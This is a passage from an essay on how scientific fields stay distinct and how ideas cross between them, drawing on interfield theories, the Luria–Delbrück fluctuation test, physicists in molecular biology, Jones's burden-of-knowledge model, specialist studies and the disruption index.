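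Geneticists went on breeding flies and cytologists examining cells. Some researchers, such as Morgan's colleague Calvin Bridges, became expert in both techniques. Darden and Maull considered whether this shared work amounted to a third field, cytogenetics, but thought it simpler to speak of two fields connected by a theory.

The case is good evidence that an important result can cross between fields that remain distinct. Breeding experiments alone could not have shown geneticists where genes are, so they needed cytology. Ideas passed easily between the two fields once someone saw the parallel, but the skills behind those ideas remained as hard to acquire as before.

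The case of genetics and cytology is weaker evidence about distant fields, because these two were neighbours that studied the same phenomenon in the same kinds of organism. Many classifications would put both under biology. Under Darden and Maull's conditions for an interfield theory, such links are most likely between fields that researchers already know to be related.

### Links without reduction

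An older tradition in philosophy held that sciences are unified by reduction. In Ernest Nagel's version, one science reduces to another when we can derive its theories or laws from the other's. Oppenheim and Putnam, who proposed that each level of nature has its own science, belong to this tradition because they hoped to reduce each level to the one below.

Darden and Maull reply that fields contain more than theories. Nobody can derive a breeding technique or an explanatory goal from a technique for staining cells. They leave open whether one field's theories can sometimes be derived from another's, but point out that hardly anyone would say the chromosome theory reduced cytology to genetics, or genetics to cytology.

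Their other examples look more like reduction. Bacteria make large amounts of the enzymes for digesting lactose only when certain related sugars are present. In 1961, François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained this with the operon theory, in which one gene makes a repressor, a substance that blocks the enzyme genes until one of the sugars binds to it. Genetic experiments could show that the repressor existed but not what it was made of. Biochemists isolated it in 1966 by testing for a substance that bound the sugars, as the theory predicted it would, and found that it was a protein.

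The five years it took to isolate the repressor also led researchers to look more closely at how such proteins work. In 1965 Monod and two colleagues proposed that binding a small molecule changes a protein's shape and therefore its activity. Their theory joined biochemistry to physical chemistry, and it grew out of a question that an earlier interfield theory had raised.

In *1953 and all that*, Philip Kitcher (1984) argues that independent assortment is best explained by the way chromosomes pair up and separate, and that adding the chemistry of their molecules would not improve the explanation. The ratios among the offspring would be the same if chromosomes were made of something else but still paired and separated the same way. His argument is a reason to doubt that biochemistry has taken over part of genetics. The operon theory can give that impression because it offers biochemical causes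 for genetic effects, and Darden and Maull suspect that causal links generally look more reductive than links between parts and wholes.

Later philosophers have disagreed about how much linking fields changes them. William Bechtel studied the discovery that many vitamins are components of coenzymes, small molecules that enzymes need to work. He argued that researchers had to rethink their ideas about both vitamins and coenzymes before they could connect them, which suggests that fields can keep their names but lose some of their old contents. Sandra Mitchell puts less emphasis on lasting links between fields. She argues that researchers integrate several models to explain a particular case, such as how an insect colony divides its work, and that a different case may need a different combination.

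Darden, in *Interfield theories and strategies for theory change*, describes how Woodward and Devonis applied the idea to the history of psychology and widened it to include more kinds of relation between areas of science. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Mendel and Molecules*, list displacement and incorporation as the alternatives to integration when theories overlap.

### Delbrück and the phage group

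The physicists who entered biology from the 1930s onwards are a harder test of this view, because physics and biology have much less in common than genetics and cytology do. Several of them helped found molecular biology. If fields stay distinct, we would expect these physicists to have needed to learn a great deal of biology, and to have brought specific things with them rather than simply applying physics to life.

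Max Delbrück was a young German physicist bored with physics, according to Genes to Genomes' *Luria Delbrück jackpots and epiphanies*. He ran a discussion group that included biologists, and in 1935 he contributed a quantum-mechanical model of the gene to a joint paper on mutations. Salvador Luria, an Italian doctor bored with medicine, read the paper while specialising in radiology in Rome. The two later worked together in the United States.

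They studied bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Phages were convenient for studying heredity because they multiply quickly and researchers can count them by their effects. Delbrück had to learn the laboratory methods from scratch, and the biochemist Emory Ellis introduced him to phage work at the California Institute of Technology. An informal network of researchers called the phage group formed around Delbrück, Luria and the microbial chemist Alfred Hershey. Live Science's *Science history experiment shows mutations arise spontaneously supporting pillar of Darwinian evolution* reports that the three later showed that phages have more than one gene and can exchange genetic information. They shared a Nobel Prize in 1969.

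Delbrück helped the phage group succeed through his preference for simple systems and for experiments in which competing hypotheses predict different numbers, not through his quantum model of the gene. The clearest example of such an experiment is the fluctuation test.

### The fluctuation test

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, it kills nearly all of them and the cloudy liquid turns clear. Hours or days later the liquid often becomes cloudy again, because a few bacteria have survived and multiplied. Their descendants are resistant too. In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, Luria and Delbrück (1943) set out to decide between two explanations for this resistance.

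- **Mutation:** While the culture is growing, and before the virus arrives, a bacterium occasionally becomes resistant by chance. All its descendants inherit the resistance, and the virus merely reveals them by killing the rest.
- **Acquired immunity:** Every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving an attack. Those that survive become immune as a result and pass the immunity on.

Nobody could check whether resistant bacteria were present beforehand, because the only way to identify them was to add the virus. Testing the survivors' offspring didn't help either, because the offspring would be resistant under both hypotheses.

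Luria and Delbrück tried to measure whether the proportion of resistant bacteria rose as a culture grew, as the mutation hypothesis implies, but the results varied so much from day to day that they seemed useless. At a faculty dance in February 1943, Luria saw a colleague lose repeatedly at a slot machine and then hit the jackpot. This made him realise that he could use the variation between cultures to test the hypothesis. Robert Robbins quotes Luria's account in an introduction to a reprint of Luria and Delbrück's paper.

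Suppose first that immunity is acquired. If a culture has n bacteria and each has the same independent chance p of surviving, the number of survivors has

mean = np
variance = np(1 − p)

where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Only between one in 100 million and one in 100,000 of the bacteria usually turned out to be resistant, so 1 − p is practically 1 and the variance should equal the mean. This is a property of the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.

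If resistance comes from mutation, the timing matters. A mutation in the last generation before the test produces one resistant bacterium, but a mutation g generations earlier produces a family of 2^g. Early mutations are less common, because the culture is half as large one generation back, a quarter as large two generations back, and so on. If we expect μ mutations in the last generation, those from g generations earlier add the following amounts to the totals for the culture:

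mean: (μ / 2^g) × 2^g = μ
variance: (μ / 2^g) × (2^g)² = μ × 2^g

Each generation adds the same amount to the mean number of resistant bacteria, but its contribution to the variance doubles with each earlier generation. (Luria and Delbrück assumed continuous growth in their calculation, which has the same consequence.) Most cultures should therefore have few or no resistant bacteria, and an occasional culture should have very many because a mutation occurred early.

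In one experiment, Luria grew twenty small cultures of the bacterium *E. coli*, each from at most a few hundred cells, until they contained about 560 million bacteria apiece. He then spread a sample of each on a plate covered with virus. The numbers of resistant colonies were:

1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 6, 107, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 64, 0, 35

The 20 cultures produced a mean of 11.35 colonies each. The variance, corrected for sampling error, was 694, or about 61 times the mean. Three cultures produced 206 of the 227 colonies, and eleven produced none. Under a Poisson distribution with the same mean, the chance that any given culture would produce none is about one in 85,000.

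As a control, Luria took ten samples from a single culture. Its bacteria were already mixed, so the counts should have differed only by chance in the sampling. The mean was 16.7 and the variance 15, as close as one could expect, so the counting method had not caused the huge variation between cultures.

The cultures with no resistant bacteria could also be used to estimate the mutation rate. If a culture has m mutations on average, the proportion with none should be e^(−m). In another experiment, 29 of 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria, which gives an m of about 1.1. With 240 million bacteria per culture, this is roughly three mutations per billion divisions.

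In all but one experiment, the counts varied even more than the theory predicted, which Luria and Delbrück attributed partly to unusually early mutations. The test couldn't show whether the mutants were fully resistant from the start or had only inherited an ability to survive infection. But the acquired-immunity hypothesis, on which a bacterium's relatives are no more likely than others to survive, could not explain the jackpots.

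A footnote to the paper credits Delbrück with the theory and Luria with the experiments, but the basic idea was Luria's. He wrote to Delbrück after getting his first results, and Delbrück worked out the mathematics. Robbins thinks Luria's own training in physics probably helped him. Even so, they used probability theory, which belongs to physics no more than to genetics. Mendel had used quantitative reasoning about inheritance in peas almost eighty years earlier.

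### Crick and Benzer

Francis Crick trained as a physicist and worked on naval mines during the Second World War. By the time he and James Watson proposed the double-helix structure of DNA in 1953, he had spent several years in Cambridge learning to study proteins with X-rays. Watson was a biologist who had trained in phage genetics under Luria.

Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur*, an essay in favour of outsiders, attributes Crick's contribution to conceptual frameworks he imported from physics rather than deeper mastery of biochemical techniques. This is partly true, since Crick had helped to work out mathematically how a helix scatters X-rays, a physics problem. But describing the discovery only as Crick bringing physics to biology leaves out most of the people and much of the knowledge involved. The model of DNA also depended on X-ray data from Rosalind Franklin, a physical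 chemist, and Maurice Wilkins, another physicist. The chemist Jerry Donohue corrected the forms of the DNA bases that Watson had been using, which allowed Watson to see how they pair.

Seymour Benzer moved into biology from solid-state physics. He took the phage group's summer course and then worked with biologists in California and Paris. In the 1950s he investigated how finely one could divide a gene. Geneticists had long estimated the distance between two genes from how often crossing over separates them. Benzer applied the same method to mutations within a single gene of a phage. He used bacteria in which only phages with a restored gene could multiply, which let him find very rare recombinants among enormous numbers of offspring. He showed that crossing over can divide a gene at many points, although many geneticists had treated genes as indivisible.

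Benzer's question about the smallest parts of a gene sounds like a physicist's, but he answered it with a technique from classical genetics. Like Delbrück and Crick, he had to learn a large part of an existing field before he could change it.

None of these three produced a theory that related what physicists study to what biologists study the way the chromosome theory related chromosomes and genes. They moved into biology, and physics changed little. This supports the view that the two fields stayed distinct, though people did more to connect them than an interfield theory did.

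The boundaries inside biology changed more. Molecular biology became its own field, and biochemists did not always welcome it. In *The politics of macromolecules*, Abir-Am describes a dispute between the disciplinary outlook of biochemistry and the transdisciplinary outlook of molecular biology, which was also a dispute over scientific authority. It seems more natural to say that a new field formed here than to follow Darden and Maull and describe old fields connected by theories.

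### How much physics itself contributed

Historians disagree about how much of the physicists' success came from physics. *Outsiders as Innovators in the Life Sciences*, by Oren Harman and Michael Dietrich, introduces a collection of case studies of nineteen people who entered biology or changed fields within it. Harman and Dietrich write that the arrival of physicists did much to stimulate the molecular revolution and brought a different style and approach to heredity. But they found that many of the outsiders already had some connection with biology, and that collaboration, often with biologists whose skills complemented their own, was crucial in almost every case.

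The physicist Erwin Schrödinger is a good example of how hard the contributions are to separate. In *What Is Life?*, which grew out of lectures in 1943 and influenced Crick, Benzer and Luria, he suggested that a hereditary code is stored in a molecule. According to Sahotra Sarkar, whose chapter Harman and Dietrich summarise, this idea owed more to Schrödinger's imagination than to his background in physics. Schrödinger was also an authority on the physiology of colour vision, so he was not a complete outsider. His attempt to bring in "negative entropy" from thermodynamics may have caused more confusion than clarity.

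But Crick thought that only a physicist would have felt the need to make the book's main point, that heredity depends on the stability of chemical bonds. An outsider can help by asking for an explanation of something that insiders take for granted, even if the answer turns out to involve little physics.

Evelyn Fox Keller (1990), in *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology*, argued that the influence of physics on biology was political as well as intellectual. Keller, who had a doctorate in theoretical physics and wrote her dissertation on molecular biology, thought that biologists gained authority by adopting the language and attitudes of physics, which had enormous prestige in the 1940s and 1950s. Money also mattered, and Harman and Dietrich describe how Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation funded researchers who brought chemistry and mathematics into biology when many biologists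 saw little use for either.

The argument from variance is equally good whoever makes it, so authority borrowed from physics can't explain why the fluctuation test works, though it might help explain which research became famous. Luria and Delbrück noted that Macfarlane Burnet had come close to proving the mutation hypothesis in 1929. Before adding any virus, he had isolated colonies that looked different, and he found that they were resistant. Luria and Delbrück's test was more rigorous and general, so it may well have deserved its greater fame, but a discovery's fame is a poor measure of what physics contributed to it.

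### The outsiders nobody remembers

A more basic problem with stories about famous outsiders is that historians write mostly about people who succeeded. Harman and Dietrich looked for ways outsiders had been sources of innovation and chose their cases accordingly. They do include David Hull, a philosopher who tried to contribute to the classification of organisms and had little effect on it. But we can't use such a collection to estimate how many outsiders have little effect, like Hull, for each one who succeeds, like Delbrück.

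The problem also makes it harder to learn why outsiders succeed. Harman and Dietrich report that people repeatedly described the outsiders in their book as confident, arrogant or cocksure. Perhaps confidence helps people enter a new field, but confident outsiders who were wrong are less likely to have a chapter written about them. The chemist Linus Pauling helped lay the foundations of molecular biology, but Harman and Dietrich treat his later move to set up his own institute to study vitamin C as a warning that intellectual freedom doesn't always lead to good research.

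Counting prizewinners does not settle this. Works in Progress examined about 200 winners of five awards in computing and neuroscience, and found 18 whose prize citations explicitly connect AI with brain science. Of those 18, 14 (78%) were at least partly interdisciplinary by training. To tell whether that training improved their chance of winning, we would need to know how common it was among people who worked on such questions without winning a prize. If the share was also about 78%, the training made no difference. We would also expect many of the 18 to have studied both fields, because they were selected for prizes that connected the two.

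The record sometimes includes less successful moves between fields. Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* quotes a researcher who had less impact and struggled to publish after switching to computational neuroscience. His citations recovered after he joined a large national laboratory. He attributes the recovery to the laboratory's research topics, its teams and the absence of teaching. If he had become famous, people might have credited his later success to his unusual background.

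A proper count would start with everyone who trained in physics and then follow those who left. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did something close to this in *Facilitating interdisciplinarity*, using the Scopus database. Of the 84,498 researchers they identified who began publishing in physics between 1991 and 2000, 72% published at least one paper outside physics after their first five years. These 60,812 researchers wrote about 817,000 such papers, an average of 13 each.

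Publishing outside physics is therefore normal for physicists with reasonably long publication records, but most of them did nothing as drastic as Delbrück. A single co-authored paper is enough to count, and the most common destination was the applied sciences, which include engineering. Qi and colleagues also left out anyone with fewer than ten papers, so people who tried another field early, failed and left research are missing here too.

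*How do boundary-crossing researchers contribute to the interdisciplinary knowledge flows?*, a related study by the same team, looked at who cites the papers that physicists publish outside physics. These papers received a smaller share of their citations from the field they appeared in than is usual for that field, but were cited by a wider range of fields. Physicists who publish in another field seem to reach a broad audience without being fully absorbed into that field. Because the measure is a share, it doesn't show whether the new field cites these papers less in absolute terms.

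Moves between fields also follow existing connections. *Migration Patterns of U.S. Ph.D.s Among Disciplines and Specialties* (Hargens, 1986) used a large survey of people with American doctorates to map fields by how often researchers moved between them. The map largely matched maps based on citations and suggested that two boundaries divided the fields. Within physics, Battiston and colleagues (2019) studied the careers of 135,877 physicists and found that most started in just three subfields and branched out later. Both findings fit the idea that researchers mostly move between fields that are already close, or move once they have experience to build on.

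These counts show that physicists often publish in other fields, but not whether those who moved did better than similar physicists who stayed. The famous cases can't show this either, but they do show that some physicists made important discoveries in biology after learning a lot of it, usually with help from people who knew more.

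## The view that specialised knowledge drives the best work

Delbrück, Crick and Benzer each had to learn a lot of biology before they could contribute to it. Some economists think fields stay separate mainly because nobody has time to learn everything, and that the best work usually comes from people who know one area very well.

### The burden of knowledge

*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), by the economist Benjamin Jones, presents a formal model of how the growth of knowledge affects researchers. As knowledge accumulates, researchers have more to learn before they can add to it. They can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a smaller part of the subject, which makes them depend on other people.

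In Jones's model, each person chooses between ordinary work and becoming an innovator. Innovators also choose an area of application, such as aircraft or drugs, and how much of the knowledge behind it to learn. Jones pictures this knowledge as a circle. If b is the fraction of the circle that an innovator covers and D is the depth of knowledge, or how much there is to learn in the whole circle, then education costs

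E = (bD)^ε

where ε is a positive number that determines how steeply the cost rises. Broader innovators have more ideas because they have more knowledge to combine, so each innovator weighs the value of those extra ideas against the cost of learning. Putting an idea into practice takes people who together cover the whole circle, which means a team of 1/b, rounded up.

Rearranging the formula gives b = E^(1/ε) / D. As the economy grows, innovators can earn more from their ideas and so invest more in education, but the depth of knowledge grows too. Suppose ε is 1, spending on education doubles and depth quadruples. Then b halves. An innovator who once covered half the circle and needed one partner now studies more but covers only a quarter of it and needs three.

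Less obviously, the model predicts that innovators working at the same time get the same amount of education, whatever their field. People can choose their field, so they crowd into the easier and more promising ones until competition cancels the advantage and innovators in every field expect the same income. If one field is twice as deep as another, its innovators study for just as long but learn half as large a share of it.

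Jones compared these predictions with data on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999 and found birth dates for about 56,000 of the inventors. Jones estimated how deep the knowledge behind a patent was by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on.

| Measure | Change over time | Where knowledge is deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first invention | Up 0.66 years per decade | Almost the same |
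| Chance that a solo inventor switches field between patents | Down about 6% per decade | Lower |
| Inventors per patent | Up from 1.73 to 2.33 | Higher |

Teams grew in all 36 categories of technology. Drug patents had the most inventors on average, at 2.91, and amusement devices had the fewest, at 1.41. Yet inventors' average age at their first patent was 29 in 31 of the categories, from X-ray technology to furniture. Larger teams had bigger citation trees even though they tended to cite slightly less.

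The results for age and switching are less certain than the result for teams. Jones included only people who first patented between ages 25 and 35, which limits how much the averages can differ, although other age ranges gave similar results. The figure for switching covers only people who patented alone and applied again within three years. As teamwork became more common, those who still worked alone may have become less typical.

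In Jones's model, breadth always helps an innovator to have ideas, and people give it up only because it takes too much study to acquire. The burden of knowledge can therefore explain why fields have boundaries even if, as the recombination view claims, crossing them is useful.

### Specialists and generalists after the Soviet collapse

The stronger claim is that deep knowledge of one area produces better work than the same effort spread over several. Psychologists have found reasons to expect both advantages and disadvantages from specialising. Expert physicists sort problems by the principles involved, while novices sort them by surface features. But experience can make people miss easy solutions. In a 1942 experiment by Abraham Luchins, participants solved five puzzles with one laborious method and then received others that also had a much simpler solution. None of the unwarned participants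 found it, while over 60% of those Luchins had warned to be careful did.

Specialists and generalists may differ in talent and may choose different topics, so comparing their careers doesn't settle whether specialised knowledge drives the best work. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) avoids part of this problem by using a natural experiment in pure mathematics. The Soviet Union had excellent mathematicians, but it restricted their travel and stopped them from publishing abroad. When Soviet control collapsed in 1989, decades of their results became available. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis, for example, asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

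Soviet mathematicians had been much further ahead in some subfields, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, than in others. The frontier therefore jumped forward in some areas for reasons that had nothing to do with the Western mathematicians who worked there. Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000 and measured how widely each had published before the collapse:

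diversification = 1 − √(Σ p_s²) (summed over 33 subfields)

where p_s is the share of a person's papers in subfield s. Specialists scored 0, because all their papers were in one subfield. Generalists were the top tenth, with scores above 0.29. "Fast" areas were those of the tenth of mathematicians most exposed to Soviet work.

The main results measure output as the number of papers plus the citations they received. After the collapse, specialists' output fell by 22% relative to generalists' in slow areas but rose by about 43% in fast areas. The second figure combines the 22% fall with an 83% shift towards specialists in fast areas relative to slow ones (0.78 × 1.83 = 1.43). Counts of papers in the top 5% by citations followed the same pattern.

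Most of that 83% shift came from generalists doing worse. Relative to earlier output, generalists' output was 37% lower in fast areas than in slow ones, while specialists' was only 16% higher. Teodoridis and colleagues think generalists struggled to keep up with many new results while also following other subjects. In slow areas, specialists had probably used up most of the good combinations of familiar ideas, and generalists could bring in fresh ones.

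The results held when each specialist was paired with a generalist who had a similar publication record before 1989, and the gap had not been changing before the collapse. They also held among mathematicians in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition for jobs can't explain them.

The "generalists" in this experiment were only modestly broad, however. Someone who divides ten papers equally between two subfields scores 0.29, about the threshold for a generalist, and even the broadest person in the sample was only as diversified as someone with papers spread evenly over four or five subfields. The experiment is good evidence that depth helps when an area is moving quickly, but all the subfields belong to pure mathematics, so it included nobody who combined mathematics with biology. Teodoridis and colleagues also warn that specialists might lose their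 advantage in a scientific revolution, when new discoveries undermine the methods they have mastered.

### What it takes to change direction

If expertise is hard to acquire, we would expect researchers to stay in their fields even when they have good reasons to move. The Soviet collapse also tests this, because many Soviet mathematicians emigrated and brought competition as well as ideas. *Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) found that American mathematicians moved away from fields that received many Soviet émigrés.

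So researchers do move between topics when conditions change, and moving can't be prohibitively difficult, at least within mathematics. But these mathematicians were leaving crowded fields, which is different from going to a new field because its ideas look useful. We also can't tell from this finding whether they did better or worse afterwards.

Another way to estimate the cost of moving is to see how much money scientists need before they will do it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. For *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied which scientists applied for this money and how similar their previous work was to the topic. Myers's 2024 lecture *The Economics of Science* explains the method, which in simplified notation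 estimates

P = α + σS + φM + δN

where P is the probability that a scientist applies, S is the similarity between the topic and the scientist's earlier work, M is the money on offer and N is the expected number of rivals. The other letters are constants to estimate from the data. With the same number of rivals, a fall of ΔS in similarity has to come with an extra (σ/φ)ΔS in money to keep the probability of applying the same. Rivals have to be in the equation because large sums attract more of them, and leaving them out would make scientists seem less interested in money than they are.

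Scientists were very reluctant to change direction. The lecture gives an elasticity of about 0.1, so 10% more money would change a scientist's topic by only about 1%. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019), an earlier summary, estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change, which is more than any common type of NIH grant provides. According to an abstract of the working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), even a "qualitatively small" change of one standard deviation takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

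The $4 million is research money, which scientists can't simply keep, and not the price of retraining. They have to weigh it against the risk of not winning and the projects they would put aside. The estimate shows how strongly scientists prefer familiar topics, but not why. Targeted grants can still be worthwhile when switching costs are high. The published abstract suggests that more productive scientists pursue these grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

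### Teams instead of broad individuals

Supporters of this view can explain breakthroughs that combine several fields as the work of teams in which experts from each field do the part they understand, so no one has to cross a boundary. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and according to a history that Jones quotes, he was probably the only person in the world who could have done so.

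This account fits the greater tail novelty of team papers and the histories of outsiders in biology, nearly all of whom relied on collaborators. In such cases, ideas move between fields while most of the researchers stay in their own.

Petersen, Ahmed and Pavlidis (2021), in *Grand Challenges and Emergent Modes of Convergence Science*, compared brain research in which experts from different disciplines work together with brain research that combines topics from different areas without bringing in experts from other disciplines. Papers that mixed both disciplines and topics had 16% more citations than papers that mixed neither. Petersen and colleagues concluded that collaboration between disciplines was essential for connecting very distant topics, but that papers which mixed topics without it were becoming common faster.

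This evidence supports the specialists' account, particularly for distant fields, but it doesn't prove that adding an expert would improve a paper. Experts from several disciplines may be more willing to join a project that already looks promising, and larger teams may attract more citations for reasons other than their expertise.

Even in Jones's model, teams can't fully replace broad individuals. A team provides the knowledge needed to carry out an idea, but the number of ideas an innovator has depends on their own breadth. Somebody has to notice that two fields are connected, as Sutton and Boveri did with genes and chromosomes. The model also assumes that finding and managing a team costs nothing. If it were expensive, breadth would be worth more, because a broad innovator needs fewer partners.

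Generalists may also be useful in teams. After the Soviet collapse, specialists in slow-moving areas of mathematics began to collaborate less with each other and more with generalists, while those in fast-moving areas collaborated more with other specialists. Whether a team needs generalists or specialists therefore seems to depend partly on how quickly its subject is changing.

### Learning time or institutions

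Changing fields is difficult for at least two reasons. Learning a new field takes time, and institutions may favour people who stay in one. Universities may prefer candidates with a clear specialty, funders may want a track record, and reviewers may distrust a newcomer. Both difficulties keep researchers in their fields, but only the time needed to learn follows directly from the limits of human learning.

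The best evidence that Jones's trends result from how much inventors must learn is how general the trends are. Teams grew, and inventors became older at their first patent, in every type of patent ownership Jones examined, including companies and governments. Academic hiring and peer review can't easily explain these changes among inventors in private firms. Inventors also worked in larger teams and switched fields less when the knowledge behind their patents was deeper, as we would expect if they had more to learn.

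But institutions can produce some of the same patterns. Firms may divide research into narrower jobs because that is easier to manage, and longer degrees can delay a first invention even if the extra years aren't necessary. *Against the burden of knowledge* questions whether new ideas have become harder to find. Jones uses the burden of knowledge to explain why productivity growth did not speed up in the twentieth century even though the number of researchers rose enormously. The essay suggests that inefficient scientific institutions may instead have wasted the extra resources.

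In the Soviet experiment, generalists in fast areas probably did worse for two reasons. They had to follow several subjects at once, and they had 31% fewer collaborators than generalists in slow areas, again relative to the period before. Teodoridis and colleagues expected the loss of collaborators, because collaborators are scarce and tend to choose people they think will succeed. If generalists lost collaborators partly because of their reputation, some of their decline was not due to what they knew, but nobody has separated the two effects.

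Myers's estimate also combines the two sources. Myers thought the high cost unsurprising given how specialised biomedical training is, which suggests that some of it comes from having to learn a new field. But he also knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Funders almost always expect new results, so a scientist who spent two years learning would have little to show in the next application. A grant for retraining might therefore make moving much easier, even if scientists learned no faster.

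Following scientists after they change direction could help distinguish the difficulty of learning a new field from institutional obstacles. If learning were the main obstacle, many should stay, because they have already acquired the new knowledge. If they moved mainly for the grant, more should return when it ends. Myers's accounts conflict on whether the changes lasted. The 2019 summary says that they faded after four to five years, while the 2024 lecture says that they persisted. Even a clear answer would not settle the question, since a scientist's old expertise might still be more valuable than the new.

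Wang and colleagues found that papers citing new combinations of journals received a cool reception. This is consistent with resistance from reviewers and readers, but it doesn't show how much that resistance discourages people from changing fields.

How much of this applies to AI systems depends on which obstacle to breadth matters more. Jones suggests that the burden of knowledge could be reduced by faster ways of passing knowledge on or by scientific revolutions that simplify what there is to learn. Jones expected human physiology to limit how fast knowledge can be passed on, but a machine that can absorb many literatures does not share that limit. In the model, innovators choose more breadth when learning is easier, because breadth still brings more ideas. If human learning time is the main reason for specialisation, studies of human specialists give little reason to expect such a system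 to stay within one field.

Some other obstacles would remain. Teodoridis and colleagues point out that scientific knowledge is partly tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and never fully write it down, and that communities differ in how they check results. A system that had read all of cell biology could still lack a technician's sense of when a culture looks wrong. It would also need laboratories, funding and reviewers, and the people who control these mostly work within fields.

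## The view that breakthroughs replace ideas within a field

If learning a new field takes years, researchers have a practical reason to stay in their own. Some sociologists see another reason, which would hold even if learning took no time. They think that breakthroughs mostly replace existing ideas, and that a new idea can replace an old one only if it serves the same function. Displacement happens when the new idea takes over that function and later work stops citing the old one.

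Li, Lin and Wu (2025) argue in *Innovation by Displacement* that ideas can be substitutes, whereas the recombination view treats them as complements that are worth more together. A microwave oven combined with a television might entertain people while their food heats, but nobody would give up a good oven or a good television for it. Similarly, a paper that joins ideas from distant fields is unlikely to replace any of them. Displacement should therefore be more likely within a topic than across topics.

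One of their clearest examples comes from computing. Long short-term memory, a type of neural network from 1997, was for years a leading way to process text. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, does the same work but trains much faster on modern chips because it processes many parts of a text at once. It has largely replaced long short-term memory, and today's chatbots use it.

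In 1962, the historian Thomas Kuhn made the replacement of ideas central to the history of science by distinguishing "normal science", which extends an accepted framework, from the revolutions that overthrow one. Li and colleagues add that how widely researchers search matters less than whether they extend the leading idea or look for places where it fails. Researchers who read only their own field's literature can still look for those failures.

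### Turing's 1936 paper

Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers* laid the foundation of computer science by describing an imaginary machine that could carry out any calculation that follows fixed rules. Turing used the machine to show that no mechanical procedure can decide which statements of formal logic are provable.

Turing's paper had seven references: Kurt Gödel's 1931 article on the incompleteness theorems, two articles by Alonzo Church, one by Stephen Kleene, and three textbooks on mathematics and logic. Li and colleagues point out that any young logician would have been expected to cite Gödel, Church, Kleene and David Hilbert, who co-wrote two of the textbooks. On their atypicality scale, a score above zero means a paper has tail novelty. Turing's paper scores −13.75, which is very conventional.

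Turing's paper is a good example of narrow reading leading to a far-reaching idea, but a less convincing example of displacement. Li and colleagues say that it displaced Gödel's article, but Gödel's theorems are still true and logicians still use them. Church's work is a better candidate for what Turing displaced, because Church had just solved the same problem in a different way, and most researchers came to find Turing's machine the more natural account of computation.

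### The disruption index

To test their view on a large scale, Li and colleagues use the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith developed for patents in 2017. It sorts later papers into three groups and counts each:

- N_a is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- N_b is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- N_c is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

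The index is then

D = (N_a − N_b) / (N_a + N_b + N_c)

and runs from −1 to +1. Suppose 12 later papers cite a paper alone, 3 cite it together with its references, and 15 cite only the references. Then D = (12 − 3) / 30 = 0.3. If the 12 and the 3 swap places, D is −0.3, and the paper counts as consolidating earlier work.

The popularity of the references matters a great deal. If 885 later papers cite only the references instead of 15, D falls to 9 / 900 = 0.01, although four in five of the papers that cite the new work still ignore its sources. Li and colleagues show that the most-cited reference has most of this effect, and give the approximation

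D ≈ d / (1 + b)

where d is (N_a − N_b) divided by the paper's own citations, and b is the number of citations to its most-cited reference divided by the paper's own citations. A paper that cites a very famous work will therefore almost always score near zero. Most papers do, and a score above 0.02 is enough for the top 5%.

### Breakthroughs that experts chose

Li and colleagues checked the index against the judgement of 20 scientists from ten institutions in five countries, whose fields ranged from mathematics to psychology. The scientists named 190 papers that they considered either disruptive, meaning that they departed significantly from earlier work, or consolidating. The disruptive papers averaged 0.21, a score that would put a paper in the top 1%, and the consolidating papers averaged −0.011. If you picked one paper at random from each group, the disruptive one would have the higher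 score about 83% of the time.

The ten papers that scientists named most often as disruptive averaged 0.58. They include Turing's paper, the Transformer paper and Watson and Crick's paper on DNA. The DNA paper scored 0.96 and displaced a triple-helix model that Linus Pauling and Robert Corey had published the same year. Li and colleagues also looked at nine landmark papers that the editors of *Nature* picked for the journal's 150th anniversary, and all nine had positive scores. The listed scores average about 0.49, although Li and colleagues report an average of 0.15 in their text.

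These results suggest that the index captures roughly what scientists mean by a departure from earlier work. They are much weaker evidence that breakthroughs displace ideas, because the scientists had to name disruptive papers. A breakthrough that confirmed or extended an idea would have gone on the list of consolidating papers. The example of consolidating work that the researchers gave them was an early observation of Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that physicists had predicted 70 years before. That observation led to a Nobel Prize. The *Nature* papers are a fairer test, but there are only nine of them.

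The two lists don't show that breakthroughs have unusually conventional sources either. Together they include 17 different papers with atypicality scores, eight of which score above zero. Among all papers, the share above zero rose from nearly 20% in 1965 to over 50% in 2020. Two of the 17 are in the top 1% for atypicality. One is Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz's 1998 paper on "small-world" networks, whose most-cited reference is a social psychologist's experiment. Watts and Strogatz were applied mathematicians, so if they displaced the experiment, they did so from another field while working on the same topic.

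Some supposed displacements also involve no replacement. The most-cited reference in the 1995 paper that announced a planet around a Sun-like star is a survey of double stars, which the discovery of a planet doesn't replace. Later papers probably cited the discovery alone because it had opened a new topic.

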